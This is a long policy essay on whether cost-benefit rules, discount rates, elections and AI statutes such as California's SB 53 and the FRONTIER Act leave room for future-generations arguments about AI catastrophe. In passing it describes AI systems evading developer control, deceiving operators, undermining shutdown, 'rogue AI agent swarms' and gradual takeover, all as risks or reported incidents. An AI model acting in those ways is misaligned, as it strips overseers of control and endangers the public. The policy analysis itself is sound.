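# Cost-benefit rules, discount rates and elections as obstacles to future-generations arguments in AI policy

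## Two arguments about AI catastrophe and the officials who hear them

Some researchers think that advanced AI could kill billions of people or permanently end human control of the future. Those who want governments to spend money or write rules to prevent this have offered two different reasons. The future-generations argument is that governments must prevent AI catastrophe chiefly because it would destroy or prevent the good lives of people not yet born. The present-lives argument is that the risk of death to people alive today is enough to justify large spending. A person can hold both, but an official who wants to act on either has to persuade voters and budget reviewers and, in the United States, follow a set of rules for adding up costs and benefits in dollars. The two arguments fare very differently against these obstacles.

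### The future-generations argument

This argument comes out of longtermism, the view that making the long-run future go well is a key moral priority. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, defend a strong version, on which effects more than a century away are, in many situations, the most important feature of what people do now. Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

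1. The future could hold a very large number of people.
2. Their lives would be good, on the whole.
3. It would be a great loss if they never lived.
4. AI could cause that loss.
5. Policy can make the loss less likely.

Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe" for an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction is the clearest example. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction does not cover every case of interest. A world in which AI systems kept people alive but permanently took every important decision away from them would also qualify. But a war that killed most of humanity would not qualify if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt, even thousands of years later.

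The case for a very large future population uses expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. Greaves and colleagues apply this to people. They suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. Over those ten million centuries, 100,000 trillion people would live. A 0.1% chance of that future gives an expected 100 trillion people, more than 10,000 times the number alive today. Settling other solar systems would make the figure far higher.

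Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* cites the philosopher David Thorstad as a critic of the 100 trillion figure, though Wilkinson finds a published reply persuasive. The figure depends heavily on the assumed risk of extinction. If humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction every century, it could expect about nine more centuries and 90 billion more people, which is still a lot, but roughly a thousandth of 100 trillion. Anyone who thinks the danger is high now and still accepts the larger figure has to believe that the danger will later fall a long way and stay low.

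The moral premises are more contested than the arithmetic. Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which it matters that people's lives go well but not that extra people come to exist. If they are right, the absence of future generations is no great loss. Others give bad lives more weight than good ones, or expect future lives to be bad overall. Public opinion on the question does not seem to be firmly held. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a 2019 survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. An advocate could read those results as a sign that the public is persuadable, though a cautious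 official might notice that most respondents did not initially judge extinction uniquely bad.

The argument also depends on the view, held by Greaves and colleagues, that the moral importance of a joy or a pain is the same whenever it happens. They think someone who could save either one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred years should clearly save the two. They accept that a pound now is worth more than a pound later, because people expect to be richer later and an extra pound will do less for them. But they reject what economists call pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later.

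To explain why AI in particular could cause a permanent loss, Greaves and colleagues picture a golf ball blown about a windy putting green. It rolls back and forth until it drops into a hole, and then it stays there. Extinction would be permanent in the same way. Rule by AI systems could be too, since very capable systems might come to make important decisions for governments and other institutions, and software that can copy itself to new machines need never wear out. Even people who do not mind extinction much therefore have a reason to accept the argument, because if later generations will exist anyway, it matters a great deal what sort of systems they live under.

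Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are rough. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century, the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put it above 10% before 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was 5% for extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. Shulman and Thornley, who collect these figures, call them the most speculative of the risk estimates they use, because human-level AI, unlike nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, did not yet exist when they wrote.

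The remaining claim is that policy can help. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants could cut the chance of a catastrophic AI outcome by 0.001%. Since 0.001% of 100 trillion people is a billion, each pound would do as much good as saving one life, and a £10,000 donation as much as saving 10,000. By their figures, the best charities working on present-day health save about four lives for £10,000. The comparison depends on the 0.001% figure, which is a guess, because nobody has measured how much a billion pounds of AI safety research changes the probability of catastrophe.

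The size of the result creates a political problem. With 100 trillion expected lives at stake, lowering the risk by one part in a billion would be worth 100,000 lives, and a government that took this seriously would find it hard to stop spending. Shulman and Thornley say the argument "overshoots". They say it could justify building self-sustaining colonies cut off from the rest of the world, paying researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and cutting Social Security and medical care to fund these measures. They conclude that no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it.

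### The present-lives argument

The alternative drops the first three premises, so it doesn't depend on how many people will ever live or whether it is good to create them. Its only premises are that AI might kill a great many people who are alive now, that policy can make this less likely, and that those people would give up something to be safer. Shulman and Thornley, its best-known defenders, calculate that a package of measures against AI, pandemic and nuclear disasters would be worth its cost even if we counted only the American lives it would save.

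Governments already have tools for assessing a claim of that kind. Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's expected gains and losses in money to see whether the gains are larger. It relies on willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. If 10,000 people would each pay at most $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is the value of a statistical life, or VSL. Discounting then reduces costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year that they lie in the future.

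The two arguments cover somewhat different disasters. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity recovers. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%. So the case for preventing nuclear war is very strong if one counts present lives, but weaker if one counts humanity's whole future. The reverse is true of underground refuges, which would save few people now living but might let the survivors rebuild. The two arguments overlap more on AI, since many of the feared scenarios involve both mass death and a permanent loss of control. But an analysis that counted only deaths would miss an AI takeover that left everyone alive, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

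### Which officials face which obstacle

Cost-benefit rules, discount rates, the pricing of lives and short electoral terms are obstacles to government decisions based on the future-generations argument, and they constrain different people.

Legislators and presidents answer to voters. A senator can vote for an AI safety bill without using a discount rate or the value of a statistical life, and can appeal to the interests of people in the far future if voters will listen, but still has to win elections. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, reports the standard view among political scientists that voters will not reward politicians for spending money today to prevent a disaster half a century away, so a rational leader leaves the problem to a successor. Shulman and Thornley add that few people know about the risks, which makes addressing them even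 less rewarding for politicians.

Agency staff, the civil servants and appointees who draft regulations, do not stand for election, though elected politicians shape much of their agenda. Phillips-Robins notes that about a third of agency regulations carry out explicit orders from Congress, that most of the rest are routine updates, and that the White House takes an interest mainly in the politically important ones. When staff write a major rule, Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, requires them to assess its costs and benefits. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, told them that the order remains in force under the second Trump administration, and that unless a law forbids it they may regulate only after "a reasoned determination that benefits justify costs". Staff who are convinced longtermists have to meet the same requirements.

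Budget offices write the instructions for those tables. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, does this; in Britain the Treasury does something similar. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) explains that OMB both oversees the agencies' analyses and issues the guidance for them, chiefly Circular A-4 for regulations. Circular A-94 covers federal spending programmes.

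A recent change to the spending rules shows how much power this gives the office. On April 8, 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94 and reinstated the 1992 version in a memo to all agencies, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025). As a result, the disaster agency FEMA had to raise its discount rate from 3.1% to 7% for every hazard mitigation project it had not yet awarded, according to *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects*, a notice from the association of state floodplain managers (ASFPM). Although neither the likelihood of floods nor FEMA's view of it had changed, a million dollars of flood damage avoided thirty years from now counts as about $131,000 today at the new rate, compared with about $400,000 at the old one.

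So an analyst at FEMA has to treat the discount rate as more or less fixed, while the director of OMB can change it, and so, indirectly, can the president, who appoints the director. On his first day in office in 2021, President Biden asked OMB to modernise regulatory review and named "the interests of future generations" among the values it should promote. OMB updated Circular A-4 in 2023, but the Trump administration rescinded the update in January 2025, so in this case the analytical rules depended on who held office.

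### Private reasons and stated reasons

An official can care about future generations without being able to cite them in a regulation or budget request. A book, a conversation or a worry about grandchildren may lead someone to take up a problem, but the official justification has to withstand challenges from courts, budget examiners and the companies that would bear the cost. The chance that a hundred trillion people might never be born may be a good reason to choose a career in AI policy. If an official put it in a cost-benefit table, though, reviewers could ask whose willingness to pay it represents.

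American law allows some gap between the reasons officials give and the reasons they act on, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, then Secretary of Commerce, wanted to add a citizenship question to the census. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the evidence showed that his department had looked for an agency willing to request the question. The Court accepted that an agency will often have "both stated and unstated reasons" for a decision, but it found Ross's stated reason contrived and sent the matter back to his department.

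An agency head might care most about future generations but propose safety tests for AI models on the ground that they would protect Americans now living. If she believes that argument and the evidence supports it, her other motive should not make the rule legally vulnerable. If the argument is too weak to justify the rule and she exaggerates it to get a result she wanted anyway, a court that discovers this could strike the rule down. Members of Congress have more freedom, because no court requires them to prove that their stated reasons for a vote were their real ones.

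Shulman and Thornley ask advocates to be more candid than the law requires. They reject the tactic of citing cost-benefit analysis in public while privately lobbying for spending that it could not support, partly out of respect for what other citizens want and partly because people who suspected it would have reason to keep longtermists away from power. They also object to the subtler practice of counting future people to calculate a cost per life saved and then comparing the result with an ordinary government threshold. An example from Greaves and colleagues shows why this is tempting. They estimate that a $20 billion asteroid defence would save lives at $400 each, counting people who might otherwise never exist, while the Department of Transportation's main value of a statistical life (VSL) for 2021 was $11.8 million. The two figures aren't comparable, because the department's reflects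 what living Americans would pay to lower their own risk of death, not what they would pay to bring 100 trillion more people into existence.

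## What AI laws and official statements say is at stake

Statutes and bills usually state their purpose, and the main American and European texts on AI almost never cite people not yet born as a reason for the policy. Several mention threats to humanity, but as a danger to people now living. The international documents that name future generations put no binding duty on any AI developer.

### The fifty-person threshold

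California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025. It applies to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

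*California SB 53* (2025), whose full text is in AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a significant part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage of over $1 billion. Serious injuries to 51 people would therefore be enough, even if nobody died. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The legislature's reasons for the law, given in its findings, include public trust, protection of the public, and the danger of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Neither the findings nor the rest of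 the act mentions extinction or future generations.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a different threshold. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), matches California's almost word for word and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The findings in the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), are vaguer than California's and mention only "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". Hochul was more direct when she signed the first version, complaining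 to New Yorkers in a post that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

California's casualty threshold also fell from 100, the figure in an earlier draft of SB 53 that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed. The Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million for 2021. At that value, $1 billion is equivalent to about 85 deaths, so the two halves of the threshold are of similar size, something like the scale of an airliner crash. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

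### What a threshold leaves out

A threshold determines whether a law applies, and a low one makes sense for that purpose. Any model that could cause human extinction could also kill more than 50 people, so a drafter worried mainly about extinction did not need to mention it.

Once the law applies, though, the size of the catastrophe makes little difference. A developer whose model might help to kill 51 people must publish the same kind of plan as one whose model might kill everyone. Both have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The civil penalty for each violation depends on its severity but cannot exceed $1 million. Yet killing all of the roughly eight billion people now alive would cause about 160 million times as many deaths as killing 51, and the gap is far wider on the future-generations argument.

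SB 53 leaves developers some room to consider the scale of a risk. They may set several tiers of risk for themselves, and the legislature states in its last finding that safety will depend in part on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". New York's findings repeat the phrase. A conscientious company could take it as a reason to do far more about the worst outcomes. But the phrase is part of a statement of intent, and the sections that create duties and penalties don't require proportional care.

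Some existential catastrophes might not meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. Under the law, a model that evades human control poses such a risk only if it could injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. A violent takeover would easily qualify. But if governments and companies gradually handed their decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, the loss could last as long as humanity does, yet there might be no injuries and no incident to report.

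Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with four colleagues in July 2026. The bill uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, but it also takes the scale of harm into account. Licensed independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of killing 60 people and another has a 1% chance of killing all 340 million or so Americans. The expected deaths are 0.6 and 3.4 million, so an assessor would have to demand far more mitigation from the second developer unless its model's expected benefits were also enormously greater.

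This balancing test resembles a cost-benefit analysis, and it is the provision in these American texts that a longtermist assessor could use most. The bill's list of definitions does not include "magnitude", so the word alone does not prevent the assessor from counting people who would never be born. But the bill defines catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and a person who never exists has not died. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte's stated aim to "protect Americans from catastrophic risk".

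The EU AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Roughly, a model has systemic risk if its reach, or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, could have a significant impact on the EU market and spread widely. This definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belong in this class. According to its opening article, the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

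The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. When they look for other systemic risks, they are told to consider, among other features, whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. An existential catastrophe differs from other disasters because it is permanent, so on this point European regulators come closer to the longtermist's concern than the American states do. They do so without appealing to future people, and their code could cover a gradual loss of control that California's single-incident rule would not.

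### Extinction as a present danger

The word "existential" does appear in American bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on the day SB 53 became law. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and no one could deploy a system trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part. The programme would measure how likely each system is to cause the "adverse AI incidents" listed in the bill, such as an AI system deceiving its operators or undermining attempts to shut it down. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for these incidents.

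Here the reference to extinction has some practical effect, because an official who ignored the subject would be failing to do what the law required. One of the programme's tasks is to help Congress determine whether AI systems could "pose existential threats to humanity". The department would also have to send Congress a plan with options for dealing with such threats, and its options for superintelligence could include nationalisation. But a bad test result would not by itself keep a model off the market. The ban on deployment applies to companies that refuse to take part or withhold information, and Congress would still have to decide what to do about a dangerous model. The programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

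Hawley and Blumenthal's stated reason for their bill doesn't depend on the future-generations argument. A stated aim of the bill is to help Congress "safeguard American citizens", and this would still be a reason to prevent extinction if no more children were ever born, because the people killed would include citizens. When the senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, their letter cited a more immediate threat, "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites, as quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

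The warning that most alarmed Congress that month was about human extinction, but it too described the victims as people alive today. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that people who build AI believe that "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports his remark alongside the Senate's response. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were then discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

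Advocacy groups made their case in similar terms. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and others warned of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They wrote that national security and "the future of American communities" were at stake, and pointed to the summer's incidents. They did not bring up the far future, although some of them have long worked on extinction risk.

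Two other proposals would regulate what AI systems can do, regardless of how many people they might kill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want developers to build in a "kill switch" that a human can activate. In *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, published by Lieu's office, Lieu speaks of preventing "catastrophic harm", and Moran says that stewardship means making sure that humans can still control what they build. People often use "stewardship" for duties to their descendants, though Moran does not mention them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, including systems able to overthrow human governments. Casar cites the "security, freedom, and lives of Americans". Sanders comes closer to the longtermist case when he says that "the future of humanity" must not be left to a few technology executives. But he is also objecting to who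 gets to decide, which would matter to people alive now even if humanity's future were short.

On September 14, 2026, President Trump called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax, as Solender reports. Yet in June he had signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes it as an order on AI security. Trump evidently sees reasons other than extinction for the government to examine powerful AI systems. Because the reviews are voluntary, companies need not submit a model, however many deaths it might cause.

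### Where officials do name future generations

The clearest counter-examples come from the United Nations. In 2021 UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. One of its objectives is to safeguard the interests of present and future generations. All 193 member states at the time backed the recommendation, but it is not binding, and it lists this aim alongside human rights, the environment and cultural diversity. A ministry could cite it in support of a rule about AI, but it does not specify how much weight to give people born in 2200 or what a developer must do for them.

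The UN Declaration on Future Generations, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, defines future generations as those that do not yet exist and "who will inherit this planet". This definition assumes that such people will exist, so the declaration is useful for asking what climate, debts or technology they should inherit. It is less help with the third premise of the future-generations argument, that it would be a great loss if they never lived at all. The declaration also promises to manage the risks of new technologies, but it is not binding either and sets no threshold for dangerous AI. Some countries have gone further and created bodies to represent future people.

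Summit declarations and speeches tend to name the danger from AI without saying who would suffer the losses that make it serious. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In the same year Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated to the European Parliament a statement by AI scientists that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The AI Act, which the EU adopted the next year, does not include extinction among the harms listed in its opening article. In September 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", but he was talking largely about weapons and human control over life-and-death decisions.

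US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

### How far wording reveals motives

None of this proves that the people behind these laws don't care about future generations. The text of SB 53 doesn't show why it leaves out extinction. Its drafters may have thought the risk was remote, or they may have taken it seriously but seen that the fifty-person threshold already covered it. They may also have expected the word to lose them votes.

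Some supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, were concerned about human extinction, although the bill itself addressed mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organised the statement von der Leyen repeated. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee opened its analysis of the bill with "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter in which current and former AI company employees warned that losing control of AI systems could end in human extinction. This evidence does not show whether these supporters were thinking of their own deaths or of the trillions of people who might never be born.

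Drafts, committee papers and letters are therefore better evidence of motive than the final wording, and private conversations would be better still. The final wording matters more once a law is in force. California's attorney general can sue a developer that makes a misleading statement about a risk to 51 people, but would probably gain little in court by adding that the same risk threatened a hundred trillion descendants.

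## Which AI decisions must pass a cost-benefit test

Federal agencies must weigh costs against benefits mostly when they write expensive rules, and the United States has made most of its AI policy in other ways. The cost-benefit test has therefore had little direct effect on AI policy so far, though it would matter much more if Congress told an agency to regulate AI.

### From a draft rule to the courts

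Suppose the Commerce Department wanted to make developers run safety tests before they release a model. Under Executive Order 12866, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews regulations, would first decide whether the rule was "significant". Ballotpedia's *Significant regulatory action* quotes the order's four grounds. A rule is significant if it may:

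1. affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or do material harm to a sector, jobs, public health or the like;
2. interfere with another agency's work;
3. materially change the budgetary effect of grants, fees or benefit programmes; or
4. raise novel legal or policy issues.

An AI safety rule would almost certainly qualify on the fourth ground, even if it cost very little.

OIRA reviews every significant rule, but only those that meet the first ground, which officials call economically significant, need a full analysis. For these, the department must follow Circular A-4 in estimating the costs and benefits of the rule and of reasonable alternatives, in money where it can. OIRA then has 90 days to review the rule, with a possible 30-day extension, and the department cannot publish it until the review ends or the time runs out. Crews (2026) counts 449 rules that OIRA reviewed in 2025,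 98 of them economically significant, in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, a survey of regulation from a think tank that campaigns for less of it.

Benefits as well as costs count towards the $100 million threshold. The Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million, which puts the value of 340 million American lives at about $4,000 trillion. A rule that cut the yearly chance of losing them all by one in 40 million would therefore have benefits of $100 million a year, enough on their own to require a full analysis. But an agency would notice this only if its staff had already estimated the probability of the catastrophe.

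Executive Order 12866 gives companies no right to sue over a bad analysis, but they can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary rules. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Environmental Protection Agency had decided to regulate toxic emissions from power plants without first considering cost. It later estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the direct benefits it could price at $4 million to $6 million, although it expected tens of billions more from reductions in other pollutants. The statute told the agency to regulate only if this was "appropriate and necessary". The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the agency therefore had to consider cost before deciding to regulate, but the Court did not require a dollar value for every effect.

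An agency could therefore defend an AI rule by describing a danger it could not put a dollar value on, as long as it had considered the rule's cost and its statute allowed the rule. Publishing a weak estimate of the danger might be riskier. In 2011 a federal appeals court threw out a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholder voting because the Commission had assessed the rule's economic effects poorly. A cautious lawyer might well advise an agency to leave a speculative figure for AI catastrophe out of the record.

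An agency that ignores a danger submits no rule, so it doesn't have to write a cost-benefit analysis. Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. To make inaction harder, Phillips-Robins proposed an executive order requiring agencies to send OIRA a yearly plan for the catastrophic risks relevant to their work, with estimates of how likely and how bad each one is.

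### Which version of Circular A-4 applies

OMB first issued Circular A-4 in September 2003. Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of the later revision, describes the 2003 text as a formal version of guidance OMB had already published. On November 9, 2023, OMB replaced that text with a new *Circular No. A-4* (2023), which changed discount rates and whose benefits count. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), agencies had to use the new version for proposed and interim final rules from March 1, 2024, and for other final rules from January 1, 2025.

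On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to restore the 2003 text of Circular A-4, and OMB did so in a memo on February 12. The revision had by then been in force for ordinary final rules for six weeks. The White House list of OMB memos shows no further change to the circular through mid-2026, so agencies apparently must still follow the 2003 version in late 2026.

However, more rules now need an analysis. Biden raised the threshold for economically significant rules to $200 million in 2023, and Trump returned it to $100 million on his first day in office. OIRA's July list of pending rules, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), uses the lower figure. In February 2025 Trump also extended OIRA's review to most independent agencies, which Executive Order 12866 had exempted. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains their new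 obligations. If Congress put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of AI safety, the commission's rules would need the same review as Commerce's.

### A limit that ignores benefits

*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), the order that restored the 2003 circular, also limits new rules regardless of their benefits. An agency that proposes a regulation must name at least ten others to repeal, and the savings must cover the new rule's costs. From fiscal year 2026, OMB caps the total cost that each agency's rules may add.

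An AI safety rule might cost developers $300 million a year and prevent expected deaths valued at $3 billion. Its benefits would be ten times its costs, but the agency would still have to find $300 million of savings elsewhere. A larger estimate of the benefits would not reduce that sum, even if the agency could include a hundred trillion future people in the estimate.

Clark interprets the order's exemption for national security rules narrowly, so it may cover less of AI safety than it seems to. The agency's cost-benefit analysis must show that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit, and for binding rules OIRA must also agree that there is good cause to skip the usual public notice and comment. An emergency could provide good cause, but an agency trying to prevent a disaster it expects in ten years would find it hard to explain why it had no time for public comment.

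The limits don't apply where a law requires a rule, so Congress could avoid them by ordering an agency to act. Clark counts a rule as required by statute only if Congress has explicitly set both a requirement and a timeframe, so drafters of an AI bill have a reason to include a deadline. OMB's director can also approve exceptions.

Agencies face fewer demands when they repeal rules. *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Shapiro, 2025) describes an October 2025 memo that cut OIRA's review time for deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28. The memo also listed benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". An agency could cite that benefit, without a number, as a reason to repeal an AI safety rule.

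### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU assess proposed legislation as well as the rules that officials write under it. British officials appraise spending and other policies using the Treasury's Green Book, under which they should value social costs and benefits in money where they can. Departments write separate impact assessments for regulation, including bills. Under Britain's 2023 framework, an independent committee examines the assessments for measures with a large effect on business, generally £10 million a year or more. The Green Book would therefore apply to a budget for testing AI models, and a department would write an impact assessment for a bill that made the tests compulsory.

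The European Commission's Better Regulation guidelines call for an impact assessment before the Commission proposes a law with significant economic, social or environmental effects. Commission staff compare several options, and a Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks their work. Staff should quantify the effects where possible, but the guidelines do not require the benefits to exceed the costs in euros. The European Parliament and member governments can then rewrite the proposal. They have agreed to assess the effects of their own substantial amendments when they think it appropriate and necessary.

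### AI policy outside the American test

No one had to submit California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act to OIRA, because they are statutes and OIRA has no authority over state legislatures. The president is not an agency, so Trump could set up voluntary reviews of frontier models in June 2026 without publishing a cost-benefit analysis. A company that agrees to such a review is not complying with a regulation.

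OMB has shaped federal AI purchases through memos, including one on efficient acquisition in April 2025 and another on "unbiased AI principles" that December. These memos are instructions to federal agencies, and OMB does not have to put them through the review it applies to rules for the public. Formal procurement regulations do fall under Executive Order 12866.

Spending on AI safety research comes under Circular A-94, which gets much less attention than A-4. Robinson reports that in 2023 OMB received 4,492 comments on the draft of A-4 and only 50 on the draft of A-94. Robinson argues that this is because companies can see what a regulation will cost them and fight it, while the link between a spending programme and anyone's taxes is harder to see. Advocates for safety research funding may therefore meet less organised resistance than advocates for a rule, though Congress still has to provide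 the money.

OIRA can review export controls on commercial AI chips because Executive Order 12866 exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but not rules on exports of non-defence goods. However, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these controls from the usual public comment and from court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a chipmaker cannot bring the kind of claim that succeeded in *Michigan v. EPA*.

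### What officials priced

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report on their most powerful AI models. According to AGORA's summary, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), developers would notify the department every quarter if they were training models or acquiring computing clusters above set thresholds. The direct costs would have been mainly paperwork. Even with twenty companies reporting, each would have to spend $5 million a year on filings for the annual total to reach $100 million.

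The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security described the benefits in words. It said the reports would help ensure that models were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried little risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or others. These benefits would have been hard to express in dollars, because a report prevents a disaster only if officials learn something from it and then act. The department had not finalised the rule by November 2024, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that called for it.

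The Biden administration's chip export rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, had much larger economic stakes. It let close allies buy advanced chips with few restrictions, limited sales to most other countries, and controlled exports of the most capable closed models. The Commerce Department's reasons included the danger that advanced AI could help adversaries develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Commerce made these claims about costs in a press release, without setting a dollar figure against the security benefits it was giving up.

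The European Commission published an impact assessment for the AI Act in 2021, after the Scrutiny Board had rejected a first version. The Commission estimated that a company supplying a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It discussed the gains to safety and fundamental rights but mostly did not put a monetary value on them. The assessment did not cover the special duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the part of the Act most relevant to catastrophe, because lawmakers added them during negotiations in 2023.

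In 2022 Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory analysis that put a value on regulating misaligned AI, and none of these three measures appears to have changed that. The 2023 version of Circular A-4, which gave more weight to future benefits, applied to both American rules when they came out, but it made little difference because no one had estimated how much either rule would reduce the risk.

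### Cost-benefit analysis as a habit

Officials may still weigh costs and benefits when no rule requires it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wrote a balancing test into their bill, though Congress could regulate AI without one. Phillips-Robins considers cost-benefit analysis so entrenched among regulators that trying to replace it is probably futile. Shapiro thinks earlier presidents also felt bound by the idea that analysis improves regulation, and tried to appear to respect it even when they overrode the results.

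However, Shapiro also says that when an analysis conflicted with what a president wanted, the president almost always won. Robinson points out that the analyses of many major regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and that some don't quantify any benefits. An AI rule with strong White House support could probably survive even if its analysis put no dollar value on catastrophe.

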